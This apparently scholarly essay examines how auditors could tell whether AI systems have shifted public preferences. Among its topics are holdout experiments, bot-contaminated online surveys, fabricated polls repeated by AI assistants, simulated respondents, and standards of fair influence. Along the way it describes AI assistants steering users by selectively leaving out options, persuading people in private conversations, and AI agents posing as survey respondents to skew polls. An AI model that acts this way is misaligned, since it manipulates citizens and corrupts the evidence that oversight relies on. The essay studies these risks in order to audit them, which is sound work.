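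Some elections are close enough for a tiny influence to change the result. David Crowley won Wisconsin's 2026 Democratic primary for governor by half a percentage point, as Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America*. If slightly more than one in 400 voters had switched from Crowley to the runner-up, the runner-up would have won.

An auditor who can put an upper limit on the effect of promotion could require a larger majority. If promotion never adds more than 10 points, any policy that gets more than 60% must have had majority support without it. But this test rejects some policies that most people wanted. If 55% of citizens already favoured Y and promotion adds only 3 points, Y reaches 58% and fails. A higher threshold also makes it harder to replace existing arrangements, which may be in place because of earlier promotion.

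### How much approval is worth as evidence

Public approval can be evidence of whether an AI system is good without settling the question. Here, a "good" system is one that passes some test other than approval, such as delivering what citizens would have wanted without its influence. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad. If good systems win approval 80% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, then out of 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, 110 win approval, and 80 of those are good. Approval therefore raises the auditor's confidence that the system is good from 50% to about 73%.

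Suppose bad systems get better at persuading people to like what they deliver, and now win approval 75% of the time. Then 80 of the 155 approved systems are good, so the same poll result raises the auditor's confidence only to 52%.

| Good systems that win approval | Bad systems that win approval | Chance the system is good if the public approves | Chance it is good if the public disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
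| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 75% | 52% | 44% |
| 95% | 75% | 56% | 17% |

The last row adds the assumption that good systems are persuasive too. Approval is still weak evidence, but disapproval is now stronger than it was in the first row. When almost any system can win people over, one that fails is probably doing something very wrong. An auditor who no longer trusts high ratings should therefore still take low ones seriously, unless someone has organised a campaign against the system.

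Approval might even count against a system. If bad systems won approval 90% of the time and good ones 80%, public approval would lower the auditor's confidence that a system is good from 50% to 47%. In the ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, worse interactions got a thumbs-up slightly more often than better ones.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, which will also change over time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) connects some performative effects to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If regulators start rewarding high approval, developers will work on winning it, which is easier than making a bad system good.

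Repeating the poll doesn't help much either. If good systems win approval 80% of the time and bad ones 75%, ten approving results in a row would raise an auditor's confidence that a system is good from 50% to only about 66%, even if the results were independent. Polls of people who all use the same assistant are far from independent, so they would raise it less. Asking people about things they can check helps more. Residents who use an AI-managed bus service know how long they wait at the stops, so its operator would struggle to talk them into approving of a bad service.

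Votes also settle disagreements without violence, so a majority that an AI system helped create can still have a good claim to decide the outcome. But an auditor who wants to know whether the system served people well has to find out what they would have wanted without its influence.

### Leaving some people out

The most direct way to estimate baseline preferences is a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of people who don't get the system. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) describes a holdout at Twitter, now X, that included nearly two million daily active accounts, all on a chronological feed. The researchers, some of whom worked at Twitter, used this group to measure how much the algorithm amplified politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

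That audit measured what people saw, not what they came to want, so it doesn't provide baseline preferences. But it shows that a platform can maintain a holdout large enough to estimate them. An auditor needs roughly 19,000 answers from each of two groups to measure the difference in their opinions to within about one percentage point. Few academic studies can afford to survey that many people, but a platform could get enough answers by surveying one in a hundred of its two million held-out users.

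The main bias is *spillover*. People in the holdout still talk to people outside it and read posts by authors who have learned what the algorithm rewards. Suppose 45% of citizens would favour X if the system didn't exist. Among its users, 55% now favour X, and their conversations with people in the holdout have raised support there to 51%. An auditor who compares the two groups will find an effect of 4 points instead of the real 10, and will conclude that most people would have favoured X anyway.

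Randomising whole towns instead of individuals reduces spillover, because most of a person's friends then get the same treatment she does. But a country has far fewer towns than people, so the estimates become much less precise. National news also still reaches everyone, and spillover may be impossible to remove for a technology the whole world uses.

People held out of a system also do something else in its place. Twitter's control group still used Twitter, so the comparison could only show the effect of the ranking, not the platform. Someone whose usual chatbot is unavailable will probably open a competitor's, so the experiment measures the difference between two chatbots. If both push users' opinions in the same direction, that difference could be close to zero even if both have a large influence.

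A holdout made up of former users may also still carry the system's influence, since X users who switched off the algorithm kept much the same opinions. The auditor needs people who have never used the system, and they become harder to find each year. People who avoid AI by choice aren't a good substitute, because they probably differ from everyone else in age, work and attitudes to technology. The best time to create a holdout is before a system launches, but that is when the company that would have to pay for it has the least reason to want one.

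### Asking before the system arrives

A survey taken before deployment has no spillover, but it goes out of date. Suppose 45% of citizens favoured X four years ago and 55% do now, and an AI system has promoted X in the meantime. The system may have caused the whole change, but energy prices may also have risen, or a scandal may have discredited Y's supporters, and an auditor cannot tell from the surveys how much each contributed. An auditor who attributes the whole change to AI will overstate its influence if other events pushed opinion in the same direction, and understate it if they pushed the other way.

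Old surveys may also lack the right questions. Nobody asked the public in 2015 how AI companies should handle private conversations with chatbots, and people had little reason to have a view. When a question arises only because of AI, there may be no earlier public opinion to use as a baseline.

Choosing which date counts as "before" is also hard. A survey from just before the first popular chatbots would be free of their influence, but many respondents had been reading algorithmic feeds for years. It could provide a baseline for judging chatbots, but not a society's AI systems as a whole.

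Staggered launches help separate a system's effect on opinion from other changes over time. If a system reaches one region a year before another, and opinion in the two regions had moved in parallel until then, any gap that opens during that year is a reasonable estimate of the system's effect. Changes in news and prices affect both regions, so they mostly cancel out. This works only if the company chooses the launch order at random, or at least doesn't start where support for what the system promotes was already growing faster.

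### Who is answering the poll?

All these methods depend on surveys, and most surveys now take place online. Language models can fill in online surveys, so poll results can be wrong about what people want even when nobody's mind has changed.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers questionnaires as invented Americans. Without political instructions, 38% of these characters preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. A short instruction to favour the Republican party while still reporting party loyalties accurately raised the figure to 97%, but the mix of reported loyalties stayed about the same.

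He also calculated how many such answers it would have taken to reverse seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. Depending on the poll, between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the poll's margin of error. So few could change the leader because the race was close. If a candidate leads by one percentage point among 1,600 people, she is ahead by 16 answers, so adding 17 fake answers for her opponent would reverse the lead.

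The effect on the majority test depends on how the fake respondents answer. If 45% of real people favour X and a tenth of the answers come from bots that choose at random, the poll will show 45.5%. If all those bots choose X, it will show 50.5%. A small, deliberate campaign can therefore produce a false majority, though random answers do little harm to a simple count. Random answers do more damage when a researcher compares two groups, because they hide real differences. *L'allarme* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, reports a warning by three researchers in *Nature* that contamination of 3% to 7% can be enough to invalidate a finding when the effect under study is small. The influence of an AI system on public opinion may well be a small effect.

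Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. In *Reply to Westwood*, David Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a supplied link is much easier than a real attack. An agent would also need to open an account with a survey company, build up a believable history and avoid the company's checks for coordinated activity. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter. They disclose that one of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

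A study funded by Prolific found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). On a thirteenth service, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400. The suspicious answers probably came from scripted bots rather than chatbots, because they were of poor quality and the chatbots that the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

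The studies used different tests and different platforms, and Prolific's participants all had good records, so both sets of figures could be right. Outsiders can't easily check them. Westwood complains that Prolific hasn't made its detector available to other researchers, and Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood hasn't released the code for his agent. Respondents in early 2026 were probably still mostly human on good panels but not on bad ones. Prolific's lead researcher told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

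Fake respondents are difficult to remove after a survey. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested trap questions, a commercial screening system, and a check against the national voter file on 11,114 people who had volunteered for an online survey in November 2024. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but none of the three methods did so reliably. The voter-file check made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

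Human respondents may also use AI. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third reported using language models for some of their survey work. Many may only want help with wording, but if someone asks an assistant what to write about a policy she hasn't considered, the survey records the assistant's leanings as her opinion.

Westwood thinks that polls which recruit people through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune to invented respondents, because a bot can't volunteer for them. Such polls cost more, and many people don't reply. Those who do may be more trusting or more interested in politics than the rest. They have also lived with AI like everyone else, so even a sample free of bots and bias would measure only current preferences and give no information about baseline ones.

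### Polls that nobody took

Some polls have no respondents. In the summer of 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published one poll that put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of her rival Crowley, and another that put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass almost 12 points ahead of a challenger. Bass cited the second poll as evidence of momentum. Neal Rothschild reports that the firm then admitted it had made up the results, and that Bass deleted her post.

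Another firm, Wedgewood Polls, made a similar admission in October, after major poll averages had included its figures. Innovating for the Public Good had been monitoring how seven AI services answered voters' questions about 63 midterm contests. It found that the firm's numbers had gone into the answers about 15 of them (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026).

People can invent polls without AI, and careful readers can ignore pollsters with no track record. But an AI assistant that passes on a false figure raises Simon's problem again. If voters shift toward whichever side appears to be ahead, a fabricated lead can become partly real, and a later, honest poll will then seem to confirm it.

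### Asking a model what people think

Companies now sell polls in which a language model simulates the answers of hundreds of different people. To estimate a baseline, a developer could train a model only on text written before some AI system existed, then ask it questions that nobody put to the public at the time.

The evidence so far is discouraging. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared artificial respondents with high-quality surveys by the Pew Research Center and found that the artificial respondents replicated public opinion poorly. They tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The political scientist James Bisbee found in 2023 that models could reproduce the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans but missed the range of views within each party. He told Mother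 Jones, for *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), that simulated answers are also too polarised because partisans write so much of the internet text that models learn from.

If a model exaggerates the differences between groups, it can change which side appears to have a majority. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 70% of one and 24% of the other support X. Overall support is 47%. If the model inflates the party gap and estimates 95% and 10%, overall support will appear to be 52.5%. The errors might cancel out on another question, but an auditor couldn't know that without surveying real people.

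A model trained only on old text would avoid the influence of newer AI systems, but feeds and newspapers would still have influenced the people who wrote that text. The model would also mostly reflect the views of people who write. And if developers trained it further to be helpful and agreeable, as they do with ordinary chatbots, that training might change how it simulates people's opinions. So a simulated poll can help researchers draft a questionnaire, but they still need real people to answer it.

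### People deliberating without AI

Organisers could instead invite a random sample of citizens to discuss a question for several days without AI. Participants would read human-written material, question experts and talk to one another, and the organisers would survey them at the beginning and the end. Because everyone would meet in person, fake respondents couldn't take part.

The participants would still bring their existing views. If an assistant has persuaded someone over several years that public ownership raises water bills, a weekend without her phone won't erase that belief. Discussion can correct it only if somebody in the room knows better. If everyone shares a false belief, discussion may strengthen it.

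Deliberation also changes more than the auditor wants. Participants end the weekend less influenced by AI but much better informed than the public. Their final views therefore estimate what citizens would want after careful study, rather than what ordinary voters would want in a world without AI, since those voters wouldn't have studied the question either. Whoever chooses the experts and writes the reading material also influences participants. People who can give up several days may differ from those who can't, even if the organisers pay them.

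The organisers could partly fix this by running two assemblies with the same experts and material, and allowing AI assistants in only one of them. Any difference in how far opinions moved would then come from the assistants or from chance. But a sample of 150 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is larger than most of the influences an auditor would be looking for. Detecting a shift of two or three points would take thousands of participants in dozens of assemblies.

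### Working with flawed estimates

Since the methods have different biases, an auditor can sometimes use one to limit the error in another. Suppose a policy that a system promotes has the support of 58% of its users and 54% of a holdout group, and had 47% support in a survey before deployment. If spillover pushed the holdout group in the same direction as the users, support without the system's influence would be at most 54%. If nothing apart from AI has reduced support since the survey, it would be at least 47%. That range includes 50%, so neither the auditor nor anyone citing the 58% can tell whether most people would have wanted the policy without that influence.

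On another policy, the three figures might be 70%, 66% and 61%. The baseline is then between 61% and 66%, which is a majority. Both assumptions could be wrong. If the holdout resented its exclusion and turned against the policy, baseline support could be higher than 66%, still a majority. The baseline would not be a majority only if something other than AI, such as a recession, had cut support by 11 points or more since the old survey.

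## Can the test be applied to how preferences are formed?

Estimates of what citizens would want without AI are often too rough to settle a close question. An auditor could instead judge how the system influenced people, and fail it if the influence was unfair, even if they are now happy with what it delivers. This requires a standard of fair influence, which political theorists were seeking before chatbots existed because politicians also influence the people they answer to.

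### Constituencies that politicians help to create

Most people think representatives should respond to what their constituents want, a principle the political theorist Lisa Disch calls the "bedrock norm". In *Making Constituencies* (2021), quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), she objects that it presupposes "that citizens form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions". People form many of their preferences while listening to candidates and campaigns. Democracy Paradox calls the result the "constituency paradox", in which voters are supposed to be the standard for judging a representative who helped to shape them.

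Disch doesn't think politicians make up constituencies out of nothing. In her interview with Clementina Gentile Fusillo, *Seeing Like a Representative* (2022), she gives the example of "We are the 99%." The slogan named a large number of people who might otherwise have had little to do with one another and placed them on one side of a conflict.

If constituencies form in this way, comparing policy with public opinion can't show whether representation is working. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) proposes to measure the legitimacy of representation by *reflexivity*, which is roughly how far people can notice and contest the claims that others make on their behalf. She applies this measure to the whole system of representation rather than to individual politicians. She also told Gentile Fusillo that analysts should look at which groups the system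 mobilises, which it marginalises, and whether there is a pattern.

In *Rethinking Representation*, the political theorist Mansbridge (2003) had already moved the standard from single politicians to the system. She contrasts traditional "promissory" representation, in which voters hold politicians to their promises, with newer kinds such as "anticipatory" representation, in which politicians try to please the voters of the next election. Like the converting system in the example of the hundred citizens, an anticipatory politician can do this by changing what voters want before they vote. Mansbridge therefore cares whether the politician educated the voters or manipulated them. Education, in this sense, works through arguments on the merits and serves the voters' interests.

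An auditor can often check a chatbot's arguments by reading them. But asking whether a change of mind served voters' interests is a content test, and content tests are hard to apply to contested policies.

### What is left to condemn?

Disch's approach makes it hard to say what is wrong with a campaigner who frightens half of a town into hating the other half. He too has mobilised a constituency, and if political preferences come entirely from representation, its members had no earlier interests for him to betray. In *Making Constituencies*, Disch plays down the fear of manipulation and worries more about "sorting", in which politicians set groups against each other by stressing some issues and minimising the rest. But she still needs some standard by which to call sorting harmful.

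She supplied one in the interview with Gentile Fusillo, where she said she believes in a broadly inclusive democracy and described this as a value commitment, not a theory. It lets her condemn vote suppression. It is less useful against a chatbot that misleads every group equally, because a system can deceive people without excluding any of them.

The extreme version of her view is implausible because many campaigns fail. Fossen points out in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that if nobody votes for a party for the elderly, old people have apparently not come to see themselves as the party portrayed them. Their response must have depended partly on something the party did not create. An auditor can learn from such failures, and should worry about any persuader that never fails.

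Fossen also thinks Disch gave up too much. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote in 1967 that a representative must be responsive to the people she represents "rather than the other way around". Disch read this as a causal claim, which is false whenever politicians influence voters. Fossen reads it as a claim about justification, that a representative must defend her conduct to her constituents in terms of their interests, while they don't have to justify themselves to her. She owes them this defense even after changing their minds, and neither she nor they have the last word on what their interests are.

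The same obligation could apply to a company whose assistant has influenced its users. The company would have to justify the influence in terms of those users' interests, and they could dispute the justification. An increase in the time people spent with the company would not count as a justification.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran want to write limits on influence into an AI system's objective. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, lets the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only if it meets five conditions on how it changes her. Two of them limit how much her wants conflict and how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and these did little to help Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist. The other three are *bounded influence*, *epistemic integrity* and *empowerment under uncertainty*.

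Bounded influence compares two paths that a person's preferences *θ* could take, one under the system's policy *π* and one under a baseline policy *π*₀. The gap between them at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[*θ*ₜ | *π*], E[*θ*ₜ | *π*₀])

where E is again the expected value and *d* is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*

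*B* is a budget for total influence, and Kanwal and Tran describe *δ* as a limit on speed.

As written, *δ* limits the size of the gap but not how fast it grows. If *δ* is five points, a system may move someone five points in an afternoon, but a system that moves her one point a year breaks the limit in the sixth year. Limiting the speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

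The budget also penalises lasting changes more than large ones, because the gap is counted again at every step. With monthly measurements, a ten-point shift that vanishes after a month uses 10 units of the budget, while a two-point shift that lasts a year uses 24. That makes sense if the worry is a feed that permanently changes whom its users follow, but it also penalises good teaching, since people tend to keep what they have really learned.

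Comparing averages misses some kinds of influence. Suppose a system pushes each user ten points towards a policy or ten points away from it, with equal probability. Every user's preference changes a lot, but its expected value stays the same, so Δ is zero. Comparing the full distribution of outcomes would detect this influence.

Epistemic integrity rules out a system that is expected to increase the error in any factual belief on which someone's preferences depend. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from this requirement and advise caution where the evidence is limited. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about their education could rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting these theories changed the preferences.

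Of the five conditions, this seems the easiest to audit. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, then quiz both groups on the facts. Participants in the persuasion experiments heard many true claims along with the false ones, and a quiz would show whether they ended up better or worse informed. However, the condition applies to each belief separately, so a system that corrected nine errors and introduced one would fail.

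Empowerment under uncertainty applies when a system has a poor idea of what someone wants. The system should then keep her options open, including her ability to come to want something else, rather than commit her to its best guess. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how uncertain the system must be for this to apply.

They also do not settle how to measure distance, how large the budgets should be or which baseline to use. They think simpler rules are enough for systems whose influence is weak and passing. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone may preserve the harm. Designers would choose and calibrate the conditions, although the name "meta-preferences" suggests that users hold them.

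### Dana's assistant, judged twice

Dana's assistant, which never mentions that her town could buy its water company, is useful for comparing bounded influence with reflexivity. Suppose the assistant also summarizes residents' opinions for the town council. Over six months, its users' average support for public ownership falls steadily from 50 to 38 on a 100-point scale. An auditor has set the total budget *B* at 30 and the maximum gap *δ* at 10.

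| Baseline | Support after six months | Gap after six months | Sum of the monthly gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that lists every lawful option | 50 | 12 | 42 | Fails both limits |
| No assistant, only the local newspaper | 44 | 6 | 21 | Passes |
| A rival assistant with the same omission | 38 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The auditor's choice of baseline determines the result. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and suggest that an educational system might need to be compared with a human tutor. The nearest equivalent here may be a conscientious council clerk who tells residents what the town could do. That baseline would favour the first row, but someone would still have to estimate what residents would think after six months of talking to the clerk.

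Reflexivity requires none of these figures. The auditor could start with the assistant's report to the council that residents want a price cap. Fossen distinguishes acting for people from portraying them as something. A lawyer acts for her client and also portrays him to the jury as an innocent bystander. The assistant likewise portrays residents as supporters of a price cap. A resident could reply "I'm not one of you" or "that's not who we are", but only if she knows how the assistant has portrayed her.

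So the auditor would check that the operator publishes the reports and its rule for leaving options out, that campaigners for public ownership can challenge both, and that someone has to respond. She would also look for groups that never formed. People who might have wanted the town to own its water have probably never found one another, whereas supporters of a price cap have a name and can see how many they are.

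The reflexivity and bounded influence tests can give opposite results. An operator that publishes its omissions and answers challenges might pass the reflexivity test even though support fell by 12 points. An operator that hides its omissions fails that test even if every rival omits the same thing, whereas the bounded influence test can show no influence in that case. This gives reflexivity an advantage for judging all of a society's AI systems together.

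Reflexivity also has a weakness, because people who have lost interest in an option don't complain that it is missing. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that users are content or that they don't know what they aren't seeing. The auditor could submit challenges herself and see what happens to them. A few unpersuaded campaigners can also help by complaining about an omission that affects everybody.

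Some of the people affected may not be users. Disch, who has served on the city council of Ann Arbor, Michigan, since 2020, told Gentile Fusillo that cities have to represent future generations and people excluded by housing costs. Acting for them sometimes means working against her current constituents. An assistant that summarises its users' opinions would have no opinions from either group to include.

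### Asking people how they may be influenced

An auditor could also let people set the limits themselves. Diana, who objected to her AI trainer's nudges when she was tired but was glad of them later, might agree on Sunday to be nudged on weekday evenings. Her agreement expresses a second-order preference about how the trainer may influence her. The auditor would then compare what users agreed to with what the system did. A single influence budget does not account for differences between users, since one may want an assistant that argues with her while another wants only facts.

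Agreement on Sunday may not be enough for a process that lasts for years. In her essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. She warns that AI could both cause illegitimate changes and prevent legitimate ones. Her standard is self-determination, roughly whether the person can steer the change herself. On that view, the auditor should check whether Diana can still question, slow down or stop the process. An assistant that kept its user believing what she believed five years ago could also fail.

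People's answers to questions about influence also depend on the wording. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. Users would probably accept "personalised guidance" more readily than "persuasion", even if an operator meant the same thing by both. Whoever writes the consent form could therefore influence the answer.

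In politics, persuading some citizens also affects the others. In the society of a hundred, suppose that all 25 converts gladly agreed to hear the converting system's arguments for Y. The 35 people who still want X have lost their policy without agreeing to anything. Losing to persuaded opponents is a normal part of democracy, but the losers at a public meeting can hear and answer the arguments. The 35 had no such chance if the system persuaded the converts in 25 private conversations. The converts' consent can't make up for this, and a platform that wanted to treat the losers fairly would have to publish the arguments its system used.

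### Standards that come with a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target of alignment with standards suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. We already judge doctors partly by the standards of their role. A patient may be delighted that her doctor prescribes sleeping pills freely, but that doesn't prove he is a good doctor.

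A reasonable model for Dana's assistant might be a reference librarian. The auditor would check that the assistant covers the main options, admits uncertainty and discloses who pays it. The auditor wouldn't need to estimate what Dana wants, or what she would have wanted under some baseline. If the water company paid for the omission, the assistant fails even if nobody's opinion changed.

Kanwal and Tran criticise a related proposal, full-stack alignment, which describes values through norms, roles and obligations at every level from software to institutions. They call it largely descriptive because it offers no mechanism for training or controlling a system to match those values. This complaint is fair for training but matters less for auditing, since an inspector can enforce a duty to disclose payments without any new mathematics.

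Doctors and librarians worked out their standards over generations, but the chatbot's role is new, so the right standards for it are harder to find. The same chatbot may be a tutor, a companion and an adviser on a referendum in a single day, and what is proper for a companion, such as taking the user's side, may be improper for an adviser. If the people negotiating the standards have used the chatbot for years, it may already have influenced what they think it should do for them.

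### Where existing rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act focuses on the means of influence. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

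A regulator therefore still needs a baseline to show what people would otherwise have decided. She also has to show significant harm, which is difficult when the only result is a different opinion about a water company. If the assistant dropped public ownership because few users clicked on it, the ban probably wouldn't apply, since nobody adopted the ranking rule to manipulate people. The article is better suited to a chatbot that lies to people about how to vote.

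The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, covers effects on society. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must regularly assess whether their services have actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, among other risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. These duties apply even if nobody proves intent or identifies a deceived voter. But the Act doesn't define a negative effect on civic discourse, and the companies make the first assessment themselves, although independent auditors review their compliance.

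These platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling the user. That gives people a choice about future influence, but the experiment on X suggests it may not undo the influence that has already occurred.

Developers' own documents go further on paper. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, said the models should not pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and counted the selective omission of viewpoints as a possible form of steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, rules out techniques that bypass people's rational agency. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection.

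These rules come closer to addressing Dana's problem than the AI Act does. But the companies write and interpret them, and can change them. The secrecy rule also works best against deliberate influence, because a model can't disclose an omission that its training hasn't equipped it to detect. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness here as in Bob's case, because years of reliance may have produced the endorsement.

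### Are views about fair influence influenced too?

That last worry applies to any standard, whether it is consent, reflexivity or a librarian's duties. Someone has to judge that the standard separates fair from unfair influence, and AI can affect that judgment too. Suppose a popular assistant gradually accustoms people to software that leaves out unpopular options. Dana may then sincerely approve of the rule that hid public ownership from her. The auditor needs a further standard to judge whether Dana came to approve of it fairly, but AI may have influenced that standard too, and so on without end.

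Asking people whether an AI system's methods were fair can still be useful, even though the objection is right that no opinion about influence is guaranteed to be free of influence. Suppose the system shifts opinion on a policy by ten points but opinion on the fairness of its methods by only two. The fairness question is then a much better guide than the policy question, though still an imperfect one. If the system shifts both by ten points, the auditor gains nothing by asking about fairness.

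Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots change people's views about fair persuasion less than their views about policies and candidates. The large persuasion experiments asked about policies and candidates, not about what counts as fair persuasion. There is some reason to expect a smaller effect on views about fairness, because a rule about persuasion also applies to one's opponents. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to support a policy has little to gain from a rule that lets chatbots lie if the policy's opponents have chatbots too. But this reasoning fails where one side controls nearly all the chatbots.

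Asking several groups can help for a similar reason. An auditor could describe the assistant's omission to its users, to users of a competitor, and to people who use no AI, then ask each group whether the omission was fair. If only the assistant's own users approve, she has grounds to suspect that it influenced their judgment. Agreement among the groups is less informative, since they may share other influences. People who avoid AI may also object to almost anything it does.

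A society can also limit the damage by making decisions easy to reverse. This gives people a way out if they later decide that the influence was unfair, though it doesn't show that the influence was fair. But successful influence can stop people from wanting a way out. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he wants to see more of them. So it is safer to schedule reviews than to wait for someone to ask for one. The council could let the assistant's permission to summarise residents' views expire every two years, which would give critics a fixed date to make their case. The people voting on renewal would still have lived with the assistant, and an operator facing frequent votes might spend more effort on being popular.

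Only a standard that doesn't rest on preferences or opinions stops the regress completely. Whether the town may legally buy its water company and whether the operator took money to hide that option are questions of fact. Even if an AI system persuaded everyone in town of the wrong answers, an auditor could still find the right ones by checking the statutes and the operator's accounts.

### Is it undemocratic to fail a system that people like?

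Someone still has to decide that accuracy or disclosure matters enough to fail a system for lacking it, and no one can decide that from the facts alone. Suppose 70% of citizens say they prefer an assistant that leaves out opinions they find upsetting. An auditor who fails that assistant seems to be overruling them, and calling her standard a condition of fair influence doesn't by itself give her the authority to do so.

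Part of the answer is that democracies already protect some rules from the current majority. A majority that likes the government usually can't cancel the next election, because people need elections to find out whether the majority has changed. The same argument supports protecting access to accurate information about the options. Voters with that access can still reject public ownership, and their rejection is better evidence of what they want.

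The preference-based test also has this problem. It assumes that satisfying citizens' preferences makes a society's AI systems aligned. A poll can't establish this, because anyone who doubts that polls should decide the matter has no reason to accept the result. So a supporter of the test relies on a commitment that precedes any poll, just as Disch does when she says she believes in an inclusive democracy.

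This reply is strongest for a short list of standards that people with opposed politics can check. It is weak for a duty to be "balanced", because deciding which views deserve equal space is a political judgment. Kanwal and Tran sensibly limit epistemic integrity to factual error for this reason, though even facts can be disputed. An auditor who required the assistant to give every opinion equal time would be telling citizens what to read. If she only required the operator to tell users what kinds of opinion the assistant leaves out, and to show them those opinions on request, the 70% could keep the assistant they like.
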